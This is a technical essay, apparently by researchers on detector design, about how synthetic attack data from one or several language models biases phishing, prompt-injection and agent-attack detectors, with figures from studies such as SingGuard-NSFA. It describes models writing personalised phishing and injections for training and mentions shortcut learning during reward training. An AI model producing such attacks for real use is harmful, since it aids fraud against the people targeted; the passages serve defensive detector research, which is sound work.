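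That fall is steeper than dilution alone would predict. If each generator's bias shrank in proportion to its share, going from three generators to seven would reduce self-bias from 0.031 to 0.013. Part of the difference may come from how self-bias is measured. The researchers drew the reference models from a pool that includes the generators, so an advantage common to all the generators would also raise the reference average and largely cancel out. Self-bias can therefore be near zero even when all the generators share the same errors. The correlation with human-written benchmarks is a better check on shared errors, and it also improved, from 0.909 to 0.937.

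Yuan and colleagues tested models' question answering on questions the models had written themselves, but an attack detector normally doesn't write its own test. They estimated that wrong answers caused 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that gives a wrong answer when writing a question tends to repeat the mistake when taking the test. They attributed only 15% and 9% to language style. Style might matter more in attack detection, where it can predict the label directly instead of just making a question easier to understand. The study supports the general claim that models' separate biases partly cancel, but it doesn't show how much this would help with attack data.

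### SingGuard-NSFA's 74 generators

Ant Group applied the argument on a much larger scale in a detector released in July 2026, which checks requests to AI agents and the agents' replies, one message at a time. *SingGuard-NSFA* divides the attacks into 185 variants, 160 concerning requests and 25 concerning replies. The developers used 74 open-source language models to write examples of these variants.

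In the first stage, each generator receives the definition of each variant in a separate prompt, for up to 11,840 query prompts (74 × 160) and 1,850 response prompts (74 × 25). It returns matched pairs of an attack and a hard negative. The number of pairs varies by model because the instructions are to write fewer examples rather than weak ones. Every generator writes both classes, so knowing which model wrote an example should be little help in predicting its label. The main benefit of using many generators here is therefore probably a wider range of attacks.

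An annotator, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, then labels each example and writes out its reasoning. The pipeline discards any example whose label differs from the generator's, along with outputs that are empty, extreme in length or just repeat the prompt. It also removes near-duplicates, but searches for them separately among attacks and benign examples because it might otherwise discard one half of a matched pair for resembling the other.

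The second stage uses the surviving attacks as seeds, with at most one seed for each combination of generator and variant. Every generator then writes new pairs based on each seed, so one model's idea can reappear in the wording of the 73 others. For queries, this allows up to 876,160 prompts (74 × 11,840). The pipeline keeps about 1,000 of the resulting examples per variant, divided evenly among the generators "to prevent any single generator from dominating". If all 74 contribute, each supplies 13 or 14 examples of a variant. The annotator then checks these as before.

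In the third stage, a Google model, TranslateGemma-27B-IT, translates every English example into Chinese and one of 131 other languages. The annotator relabels the translations, and the pipeline drops those whose label has changed. Finally, a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, serves as verifier by labeling every example again, and the pipeline removes any whose new label differs from the existing one.

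The finished training set contains 935,405 query examples, 508,675 of them benign, and 274,034 response examples, 157,250 of them benign. Treating the generators equally did not make all attack types equally common. The query examples include 174,701 attempts to steal sensitive information but only 13,477 attempts to waste an agent's computing resources.

Although 74 models write the examples, only a few determine which examples stay in the data and how they are worded. Both models that check labels come from Alibaba, and both are also among the generators. The detector is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5, another Alibaba model, so if the annotator misjudges a kind of attack, the detector may be inclined to make the same mistake. The translator has more influence on wording, since it produces two translations of each English example and so wrote two-thirds of the texts before filtering. It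 translates both attacks and benign examples, so its style shouldn't reveal the label, but it does make texts by different generators more similar.

Ant Group's researchers labeled their test data with a more varied group of models, seven from five providers. An example stayed in the test set only if at least four models agreed on its label. But most of the test examples came from the same four-stage pipeline as the training data, with different prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they built the list of attacks, the training data and most of the tests themselves, which may inflate their results.

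*SingGuard-NSFA* reports three ablation experiments, which measure the effect of changing one part of the system, but none varies the number of generators. One compares first-stage data, second-stage data and both together. It shows what the second round of writing adds, but cannot show whether 74 generators are better than ten or one.

### Equal shares and weighted shares

A dataset made with several generators can still be unbalanced, because models given the same task produce different amounts. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), five models used people's social media posts to write personalized phishing e-mails. The researchers told the models to abstain when they couldn't write a convincing e-mail from a person's posts. The open models, Gemma and Llama, wrote the most e-mails, and Gemini abstained most often.

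Simply pooling such output would give the most productive generators the largest shares. If A produced 70% of the attacks in the worked example and three other generators produced 10% each, the style ratio would be 8.7, closer to the 12 for A alone than to the 3.75 for equal shares.

The Ant Group pipeline prevents this only in its second stage. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes no equal division for the first stage, which supplies about half of the query data and a fifth of the response data. The equal division in the second stage comes before the annotator's check, so generators whose examples fail more often still end up with smaller shares. Since the pipeline filters attacks and benign examples separately, a generator could lose many attacks and keep most of its hard negatives. Its style would then be slightly more common among benign examples, so authorship would again help predict the label.

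Some developers limit how many examples they take from each dataset rather than from each generator. For a later version of its detector, *GuardNet* (2026) took at most 50,000 examples from each source so that large datasets would not dominate. But if the same model wrote several of the datasets, it could still have written most of the attacks.

Equal shares aren't necessarily ideal, since a generator that writes unrealistic attacks would contribute as much data as a good one. Yuan and colleagues' method starts with equal weights and calculates how every model performs on the combined benchmark. It then gives more weight to benchmarks whose results agree with the combined results, and repeats the calculation until the weights settle. These weights had a correlation of 0.861 with the generators' actual self-bias, compared with 0.343 for weights based on a model's accuracy. This suggests that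 giving the strongest model the largest share is a poor way to reduce bias.

The method needs several generators to work. With three, the correlation was 0.453, and weighting reduced self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030. With seven, the correlation was 0.948, and self-bias fell from 0.008 to 0.005. A developer with three or four generators would therefore gain little by replacing equal shares with a complicated weighting rule.

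The method is also risky for attack data because it gives a larger share to generators that agree with the majority, and a generator that disagrees may be the only one that writes a certain kind of attack. Reducing its share would dilute its habits but also lose some of the coverage that mixing is meant to provide. It seems safer to reject poor examples individually and keep the generators' shares roughly equal.

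### Counting providers instead of models

Models from one provider often share training data and methods, so their outputs probably share more patterns than those of models from different providers. The number of generators can therefore overstate the variety of a mixture. *SingGuard-NSFA* groups its 74 generators into model families from nine providers.

| Provider | Model families | Generators |
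|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen, including QwQ | 30 |
| Ant Group | Ling, Ring, LLaDA | 14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 9 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM | 9 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | 5 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | 4 |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS | 1 |
| Google | Gemma | 1 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | 1 |

If every generator contributed equally, Alibaba's models would write 41% of the examples, and Google's and OpenAI's would write 1.4% each. Dividing 1 by the sum of the providers' squared shares, a simple measure of concentration, gives 4.2, so the mixture is about as concentrated as one split equally among four providers.

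In the worked example, suppose all of Alibaba's models used the stock phrase in 60% of their texts and every other model used it in 5%. With equal shares for the 74 models, the style ratio would be 5.5, which is worse than the 3.75 for four generators from four providers. With equal shares for the nine providers, it would be 2.2, but a single small model, Gemma 3 12B, would then have to write as many examples as all 30 of Alibaba's models together. Limiting each provider's share to perhaps a fifth would be a reasonable compromise.

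*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* uses synthetic phishing written with commercial services such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Using two providers is a modest start, because a habit peculiar to one of two equally used generators would still have a ratio of 6.5 in the example.

A provider's name is an imperfect guide to how independent a model is. One of the seven generators Yuan and colleagues used was a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its own larger model, so it may share traits with both companies' models. Yuan and colleagues chose their mixtures at random from the seven and did not compare mixtures from one provider with mixtures from several. Their results show that adding models helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on using different providers.

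### Which generator writes which attack

A mixture can be balanced overall and still fail if each generator writes a different type of attack. Suppose four generators each write a quarter of the attacks, but A writes all the fake invoices and the other three write the password requests, prize notices and delivery notices. A's phrase still occurs in 18.75% of all attacks, but it occurs in 60% of the fake invoices.

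A detector can recognise an invoice by its content, so it can learn how much the phrase matters for invoices in particular. Each attack type is then in effect a single-generator dataset. Among invoices the style ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12, the same as when A wrote everything. The detector would again give 0.68 to a human-written fake invoice without the phrase, and miss it.

Authorship would also predict the type of attack. If the detector has to name the type, a text containing the phrase is 12 times as likely to be a fake invoice as a password request, whatever it asks for. The detector might then label a password request by A as an invoice. An analyst could therefore follow the wrong procedure even when the detector correctly flags an attack.

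The remedy is to ask every generator for every type of attack and balance the shares within each type, as the Ant Group pipeline does in its second stage. However, *SingGuard-NSFA* notes that some generators produced no valid attacks for some variants. If only three of the 74 generators could write a certain variant, the detector would learn it from just those three, with about 333 of the 1,000 examples coming from each. Developers can find such cases by counting the examples from each generator for each type after filtering, and then add another generator or human-written attacks where the count is low.

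Researchers can also seek variety in the attacks without changing the generator. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) used only GPT-4.1 to write prompt injections for training language models to resist them. It evaluated the dataset on whether the injections appeared in different parts of the input, covered different applications, varied in complexity and met their specifications. Working from a detailed list like this can fill many of the gaps that a second generator might fill, and it costs less than using more models. But a dataset could do well on all four criteria and still have one model's phrasing throughout, so the bias from using a single generator would remain.

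## The case that mixing leaves shared artefacts in place

Mixing generators dilutes an artefact only if some of the generators lack it. A shared artefact, which all of them produce, appears in the same proportion of the attack data however many generators the developer adds. Shared artefacts may be common, because language models learn from similar material and developers usually send every generator's output through the same pipeline.

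In the worked example, mixing four generators worked because only A used the stock phrase often. If all four use it in 60% of their texts, the style ratio goes back to 12. The detector again gives 0.68 to the human-written attack and 0.71 to the harmless text with the phrase, so both errors return. Changing the shares w(g) in the mixture formula makes no difference, because p(s | g) is the same for every generator and the shares add up to 1.

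The models probably share many habits only in part. The table gives the style ratio for a text that contains the phrase, assuming equal shares. The phrase appears in 60% of A's texts and 5% of human texts.

| Use of the phrase by the other generators | 1 generator | 2 | 4 | 10 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 6.5 | 3.75 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 30% | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 60% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

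In the middle row, mixing removes the part of the habit that is peculiar to A, and the ratio never falls below 6.

A developer could easily miss this, even with a natural check such as a leave-one-generator-out test, which means training on all generators but one and testing on attacks by the one left out. Suppose again that every text has a content ratio of 5 or 0.2, so that the detector flags exactly the texts with the phrase. If the left-out generator shares the habit, the detector catches 60% of its attacks, the same as for the generators in the training data, and the test shows no loss. But the detector still catches only 5% of attacks by people.

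### How alike the outputs of different providers are

The best-known evidence of similarity between models is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses into vectors that represent meaning and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different providers, scored 0.81. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models "may not yield true diversity" when their training overlaps.

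These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how alike two independent answers to the same request would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models to measure this. The original study's point of comparison was responses to different requests, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. But responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.75 between two phishing e-mails written from the same instruction may therefore show little more than that both generators followed it.

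Schaeffer and colleagues still found some unexplained similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs Schaeffer and colleagues used. However, each original pair in that comparison came from a single model, so the excess partly reflects models repeating themselves and is weaker evidence of similarity between providers.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.657 between different people's responses, 0.750 between different models' responses, and 0.857 between repeated responses from one model. On this scale, using several models recovers about half of the variety lost by using one model instead of several people, though the human figure is based on only about three people per request. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found the same pattern on standard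 creativity tests, even after controlling for the structure of the responses.

A single similarity score doesn't reveal which traits the models share. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, therefore compared 18 models on 25 separate measures. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_intra is the average distance between responses by one model to the same request, D_inter is the distance between responses by different models, and D_random is the distance between randomly chosen responses to any request. N is 1 if switching models adds no variety and 0 if different models' responses are as far apart as random ones.

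| Trait | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.905 |
| Emotional profile | 0.797 |
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.715 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.242 |
| Opening formula | 0.115 |
| Closing formula | 0.101 |

Mixing should therefore work well against stock openings and closings, like those in the worked example, but poorly against a scenario or emotional tone that the models share. The trend also favours mixing. Between 2024 and 2026, models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, while each model's own responses became more alike on 17 of 22.

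A trait that all models share does no harm if the people who wrote the benign texts share it too, and Qiu and colleagues did not compare the models with people. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) does use human text as its reference. It scores a collection of documents by how far the collection departs from human writing in variety of vocabulary, frequency of rare word sequences, and how much several small language models disagree about the probability of each text. When the researchers held out whole families of generators, the score could still rank collections almost as well by how much synthetic text they contained. Some departures from human writing must therefore recur across families, although the experiments used mostly very small open models. The privacy tests described earlier also support this, since they misclassified text from another provider's model as training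 data.

Models also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), pairs from a set of 71 models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. A developer who picks the best model from each provider may therefore get less independence than expected.

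### Sources in the models

Overlapping pretraining text is one likely source of shared artefacts. All the large models learn from much of the same public internet, and if that text often repeats a stock phishing story, each model may reproduce it when asked for a phishing e-mail.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether such preferences exist before a model learns to follow instructions. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that taught the format without mentioning any of five test topics. The model then favoured one comparison for each of four topics. Adding one training example of the favoured comparison raised its frequency to between 48% and 92%, while adding one that compared the topic to food had no effect. For the topic of time, the model adopted the food comparison only after training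 on five to seven copies of the example.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning amplifies preferences from pretraining more than it introduces new ones. They studied one small model writing metaphors, so extending this conclusion to attack data from several providers' models is an inference. But tuning also makes models differ in some respects. Qiu and colleagues found that each model's own conventions emerged during instruction tuning in both training pipelines they examined. Pretraining may therefore account for much of the content that models share, and tuning for many of their differences in form.

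A developer can look for an artefact of this kind by counting the pretexts, such as a suspended account or an unpaid invoice, in each generator's attacks. A pretext that is the most common with every generator but much rarer in collected phishing is probably a shared artefact. The comparison with real attacks is essential because models can also agree on something that people commonly write. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, 15 models from three providers compared time to a river in 80.5% of their metaphors, but people have made that comparison since antiquity.

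Models can also acquire habits from each other's outputs, which may be why the classifier attributed most of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. In a more extreme case, Kim and colleagues report that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that product descriptions by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases. They mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open.

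Inherited phrases should show up as long word sequences that several generators use and people rarely do. Before counting them, the developer should exclude words taken from the instruction. In the product descriptions, for example, one of the shared phrases contained "bold", but the request had asked for "bold designs".

### Sources in the pipeline

When several models share a prompt template, they all follow the same plan. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of prompt for ChatGPT and Llama 3. The prompt gave the model a role and instructions to impersonate trusted American brands, include misleading links, match the subject line to the message and keep to a realistic length. Each instruction could leave the same artefact in both models' emails. A detector trained on those emails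 might learn that phishing always names a well-known brand.

The wording of a prompt matters as well as its requirements. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor. The most effective one raised a measure of how many independent directions the responses varied in from 13.8 to 44.8, but the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Rewording a template may therefore vary the expression of attacks much more than their substance. To check whether a template leaves detectable traces, a developer can have one generator write the same attack type from two templates and test whether a classifier can tell the results apart.

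Seed examples have a similar effect. Kulal and colleagues included sample e-mails in the prompt partly to make the output less random. Generators that receive the same samples are likely to imitate the same structure. If the developer uses ten seeds with four generators, the data may contain ten basic attacks in four styles. The developer can see this by grouping the finished examples by their closest seed, especially if a few groups contain examples from every generator.

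A single annotator, as in the Ant Group pipeline, can wrongly reject the same type of attack from every generator. Suppose a quarter of the generated attacks belong to a type that the annotator accepts only 20% of the time, and that it accepts all the others. After filtering, that type makes up 6.25% of the attacks instead of 25%, whether one generator wrote them or 74 did.

Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges in place of an answer key. The judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions the judges themselves had got wrong. An annotator that discards a real attack because it looks harmless is also rejecting a correct answer.

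Adding annotators helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and the 60% agreement on wrong answers suggests they often don't. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), which concerns judgements of what matters in a text, warns that "a population simulated from several models is not several populations". A more reliable check is to have people label a random sample of the discarded examples and count the real attacks of each type.

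Using one translator can also give all the non-English data a common style. Sun and colleagues found that the original model's traces remained largely recognisable after translation, so translated attacks may carry both the generator's style and the translator's. Even when the translator's style does not predict the label, the training data contains no attacks originally written in the target language. A developer can measure the problem by translating some human-written texts and testing whether a classifier can separate them from texts that people wrote in that language. Asking each generator to write directly in the target language removes the translator's influence, but some similarity remains, since *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* found models more alike than people in every language tested except Basque.

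By default, models differ considerably in the length and formatting of their output, as the table of traits shows. The pipeline can remove these differences by imposing a word limit, discarding very short and very long examples, or requiring fixed fields. Kulal and colleagues had both models return a sender, a subject and a message body. If the benign texts come from elsewhere, this uniformity becomes a cue that distinguishes the attacks from them. A simple classifier given only length, line breaks and punctuation will reveal the cue by scoring well above chance. Stripping capitals, numbers and special characters, as Kulal and colleagues did before classification, removes many formatting cues but leaves length.

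### Refusals as a selection effect

Commercial models refuse many requests for attacks and sometimes respond with a weakened version. A synthetic dataset therefore contains only the attacks that safety-trained models agree to write. If a developer requests two attack types equally often and the generators comply 90% of the time for one and 10% for the other, the dataset will contain nine times as many of the first. Mixing generators corrects this only if they refuse different requests.

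In the earlier calculation, four generators had a 0.8% chance of all omitting a type of attack, assuming each had an independent 30% chance of omitting it. If half of that 30% instead comes from a rule common to all providers, such as a ban on a certain subject, the chance that all four omit the type rises to about 15%, and adding more generators barely lowers it.

The phishing study by Kulal and colleagues shows how severe the selection can be. They generated about 300 e-mails with ChatGPT and Llama 3 and kept only 88, 43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama. Many of the e-mails did not convincingly resemble phishing, which the researchers attribute to the models' guardrails. They then chose the 88 by hand for realism and adherence to the prompt, so the e-mails were filtered by both the models' safety training and the researchers' idea of a phishing e-mail. Splitting the set almost equally between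 two providers does not protect against either filter.

Detectors trained on older phishing and on Enron's legitimate mail caught between 47% and 100% of the 88 e-mails, depending on the classifier and the features. The higher figures may overstate how well the detectors work, because the e-mails that were hardest to recognise as phishing may have been among those discarded. All the legitimate mail in the study came from Enron, so the study does not show how often these detectors would flag a harmless e-mail written by ChatGPT or Llama.

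Developers can look for this effect by recording every refusal and rejected output by generator and attack type. Mixing has not covered the types with low completion rates across all providers. Attacks written by people or by a model without safety training would fill some of these gaps.

### What carries over to an unfamiliar generator

If every artefact were shared, a classifier trained to detect text from some language models would also detect text from any other. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this holds, using classifiers that separate machine-written text from human writing and do not look for attacks. The paper trains them on RAID, a collection of text from 11 language models in eight domains, and tests them on two other collections.

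| Classifier | Test collection | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | RAID | 98.9% | 11.8% |
| BERT | CHEAT | 99.2% | 45.7% |
| BERT | M4 | 58.7% | 25.8% |
| New method | RAID | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| New method | CHEAT | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| New method | M4 | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The new method, which learns to group texts by style, transferred almost perfectly to CHEAT, which consists of academic abstracts, a genre that RAID also contains. BERT, a standard text classifier, also recognised nearly all the machine-written abstracts but mistook almost half of the human ones for machine text. On M4, which includes informal writing from Reddit, the new method missed 96% of machine-written texts.

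Sandhan and colleagues attribute the failure on M4 mainly to the change in the kind of text, but the generators changed at the same time, so the results can't separate the two causes. The results do suggest that some traces of machine authorship carry over within a genre and that few carry over from formal to informal writing. An attack detector trained on synthetic e-mails could therefore rely on a shared artefact that works for other polished e-mails but is useless for chat messages.

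Another of their experiments shows that part of each model's style is specific to that model. The researchers gave the new method 25 examples each from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two models absent from its training data, and updated its average representation of machine text without retraining it. Detection of both models improved substantially. If the relevant traces had all been common to all models, the extra examples would have added little.

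### When attackers use language models too

Advocates of mixing can reply that a shared artefact does less harm if real attackers also use language models, because real attacks would then contain the same artefact and a detector that relied on it would still catch them. This reply holds only if honest writers use models less than attackers do.

The worked example illustrates this condition with a detector trained on four generators that all use the phrase in 60% of their texts. The detector flags exactly the texts that contain the phrase. When it is deployed, some attackers and some honest writers write with a model, and everyone else uses the phrase in 5% of texts. The last column gives the correct style ratio for these conditions, but the detector always applies a ratio of 12.

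| Attacks written with a model | Benign texts written with a model | Recall | False positive rate | Correct style ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Only the first row matches the training data. When attackers and honest writers use models equally often, the phrase does not help distinguish attacks from harmless text. When honest writers use models more often, the phrase is evidence that a text is harmless.

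The reply also applies to some artefacts better than others. Attackers who use the same commercial models will reproduce habits from pretraining and tuning, but they won't share the developer's template, seed examples or translator, and they have no reason to discard attacks that the developer's annotator fails to recognise. Attackers who use models built for crime, such as the WormGPT and FraudGPT services that Kulal and colleagues mention, also won't face the same refusals.

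Attackers may also edit what a model writes. Sandhan and colleagues found that adding quotation marks and attributions made their classifier mistake 8.5% of machine-written texts for human writing, and adding typing errors made it mistake 3.3%. Light editing may leave most traces intact, which supports the advocates. But these edits were automatic, and a person who rewrites the opening and shortens the message could remove considerably more.

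The reply does not apply to attacks written entirely by people. The fake-news classifiers described earlier missed many fakes written by people and rejected many true stories that ChatGPT had reworded. Those classifiers learned from one generator, but a detector trained on several could make the same two errors if the generators share an artefact. Wrongly rejecting genuine text is likely to become more common as more people use a model to polish ordinary e-mail, whatever attackers do.

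## The case for controlling authorship and prompts instead of adding generators

An alternative to mixing generators is to have the same generator write both the attacks and the benign texts from the same instructions. Supporters of this approach argue that a generator's habits do harm only because they predict the label. If a stock phrase is as common in benign texts as in attacks, a detector gains nothing by relying on it, even if one model wrote all the data.

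### Matched pairs and the authorship term

A matched pair is an attack and a hard negative that the same generator wrote from the same instruction. The instruction might describe an unpaid invoice and ask for two e-mails about it, one from a fraudster and one from a real supplier.

Let a(g) be the share of attacks that author g wrote and b(g) the share of benign texts, counting people as one of the authors. If style depends only on the author, the style ratio is

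p(s | attack) / p(s | benign) = Σ a(g) p(s | g) / Σ b(g) p(s | g)

If a(g) equals b(g) for every author, the two sums are the same. Their ratio is then 1 for every style in the data, and its logarithm, the authorship term, is 0. This holds for any number of generators, including one, and even when all the generators share a habit, which mixing can't fix.

The table applies this to the two texts in the worked example, with the alarm threshold still at 0.7.

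| Who wrote the training data | Style ratio with phrase | Style ratio without phrase | Score of human-written attack | Score of benign text with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrote the attacks, people the benign texts | 12 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Four generators wrote the attacks, only A has the habit | 3.75 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Four generators wrote the attacks, all have the habit | 12 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
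| A wrote the attacks and a quarter of the benign texts | 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| A wrote both classes | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

When A writes everything, the scores are the same as those from content alone.

Using the same prompt for both classes matters, as does using the same generator. The phishing prompt described earlier asked for well-known brands. If it were used only for the attacks, brand names would predict the label regardless of the source of the benign e-mails. Using the same prompt to produce legitimate e-mails from those brands would prevent this.

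Pairing has a drawback when style is real evidence of an attack. If attackers use language models more than honest writers do, for example, a detector that ignores style discards a useful clue.

### Combining pairs with real benign text

Developers usually want some real benign text in the training data, because the detector will have to handle real traffic. Fortunately, the generator doesn't have to write all the benign texts to limit the bias. If A writes all the attacks and a share b of the benign texts, the style ratio is

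p(s | A) / [b p(s | A) + (1 − b) p(s | people)]

which can never exceed 1/b. If A writes a quarter of the benign texts, no habit of A's can make a text look more than four times as likely to be an attack, however rare the habit is among people.

Mixing generators sets no such limit. Suppose people use the phrase in only 0.1% of their texts instead of 5%. If A writes all the attacks and people write all the benign texts, the style ratio is 600. Adding three generators that use the phrase as rarely as people do reduces it to 151, whereas having A write a quarter of the benign texts reduces it to just under 4.

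The limit works in only one direction. A style that people use but A never does would still count as a sign of safety. This is why the human-written attack scores only 0.71 in the fourth row of the table. As with mixing, adding attacks written by people would correct this.

Removing the human-written benign texts would also make the shares equal, but training would then include no human writing. The formula does not cover styles that are absent from both classes, and how the detector treats them depends on how well it generalises.

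### When a model writes attacks in a different style

The derivation assumes that a generator has one style, but a model may write differently when asked for an attack, for example by adding warnings or using more formal language. Style would then predict the label because p(s | A, attack) would differ from p(s | A, benign), even though the authorship term would still be zero.

A modest difference does little harm in the worked example. If A uses the phrase in 60% of its attacks and 30% of its hard negatives, the style ratio is 2, and the two texts score 0.74 and 0.29. The detector classifies both correctly as long as the phrase appears in more than about 14% of A's benign texts.

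Refusals could cause a larger difference, since they have a recognisable style and are most likely when the request is harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that even a helpful-only model sometimes refused or went off topic, and they say it is crucial to filter out such responses.

The developer can also make the two halves of a pair more alike by having the generator edit one into the other. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) studied multiple-choice questions in which the right answer came from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. In all ten programming questions that Xin checked by hand, the wrong answer was the right one with a single token changed. Xin then trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones using five surface statistics, such as how often rare words occurred and how much sentence length varied. On the programming questions,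 the classifiers' AUROCs were 0.416 and 0.503, no better than guessing.

An attack generator could do something similar by replacing a request for a password with a harmless reminder and leaving the rest of the e-mail unchanged. A classifier like Xin's would then provide an easy check. If it can separate the attacks from their hard negatives without using the content, the pairs still differ in style.

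When an attack and its benign counterpart are very similar, their labels may be wrong. Sharma and colleagues trained one version of their detector without the examples from automated attack generation because the supposedly benign ones were too similar to forbidden content.

### Attacks that the generator never writes

Pairing doesn't help with attacks that are missing from the data, such as those that A refuses to write.

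Researchers who build detectors for AI-generated images have run into a similar limit. In early training sets, the photographs and fake images came from different sources, so detectors learned differences in subject, size and file format. Developers later made a fake from each photograph by passing it through a model that compresses and rebuilds images, so that each pair matched in all three respects.

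Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* that training on pairs from a single process still leaves an "artifact bias", because the detector learns the traces of that process and misses others. One detector trained on such pairs averaged 90.0% accuracy on images from diffusion models but 72.5% on images from GANs, another family of image generators.

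Li and colleagues made a second set of pairs by shrinking each photograph and restoring it with a GAN. A single detector trained on both sets did not reliably combine their strengths. Training a separate detector on each set and then learning how to combine the two detectors raised accuracy to 92.2% on diffusion images and 89.8% on GAN images.

The second set probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The earlier method reached 92.5% and 89.2% without it, by using a newer underlying image model. With that newer model, the combined detector reached 95.1% and 94.1%, a smaller gain.

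The comparison with attack detection is limited because an image detector is meant to detect the artefact, while an attack detector should not rely on it. Paired images therefore differ only in the artefact, whereas paired texts should differ only in the request they contain. A second image process helps an image detector by supplying new artefacts, but an attack detector needs new kinds of attack. In both cases, pairing controls how the two classes differ without adding variety to either.

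Supporters of pairing can accept this and still prefer to fill the gaps with a helpful-only model or human writers, since models from different providers often refuse the same requests. If a developer does add a generator, that generator should also write hard negatives, as all 74 generators do in Ant Group's pipeline.

### Artefacts that training does not exploit

Even if authorship predicts the label, a model may not learn to use it. Xin tested this with the same multiple-choice questions, which come from GooseReason-0.7M, a dataset of 700,000 that developers use to train models by rewarding correct answers. People wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a model in training could learn to pick the human-written option without solving the problem.

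The surface classifier found a weak trace of authorship, with an AUROC of 0.562 across 315,499 answer options. Xin then trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, one on the original questions and the other on a version in which a language model had reworded every option, so that all the options went through the same process. For the programming questions, the rewording changed only names, comments and formatting, to avoid accidentally correcting the wrong answers.

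To test whether the models relied on authorship, Xin measured their accuracy on reworded questions before and after restoring the original wording of one wrong option. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the model trained on the original data and by 2.7 points for the other model. Training on the original data had therefore not made the model more sensitive to this change.

This is weak evidence that detectors ignore artefacts. Xin trained each model once, for 60 steps, and the models' accuracy ranged from 19% to 30% on questions where guessing gives 25%. Models that had barely learned the task may not have had time to learn a shortcut either. The test is also hard to interpret because a language model wrote the wrong option that Xin put back, so a model that favoured human-written text might not have chosen it. Finally, the authorship signal was much weaker than the signals classifiers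 have found in ordinary chat responses.

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) gives more informative evidence from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn the shortcut of answering "yes" when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The HANS test set contains examples where this shortcut fails.

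Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned one Llama 2 7B model to write new examples for every label. They used up to 73,080 of these to continue training classifiers already trained on 0 to 391,722 human-written examples. They expected accuracy to rise on an ordinary test and fall on HANS, but this pattern appeared clearly only for the classifier that had started with 20,000 examples. Additional human-written data usually helped more on HANS, or did less harm, than the synthetic data.

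Their counts suggest why the effect was small. Complete word overlap occurred in 3.9% of the synthetic examples where the second sentence followed from the first, compared with 1.6% of the human-written ones. But the generator also produced more overlap in the other examples, so the cue predicted the label only slightly better. Its likelihood ratio, calculated from these counts, rose from about 18 to 21.

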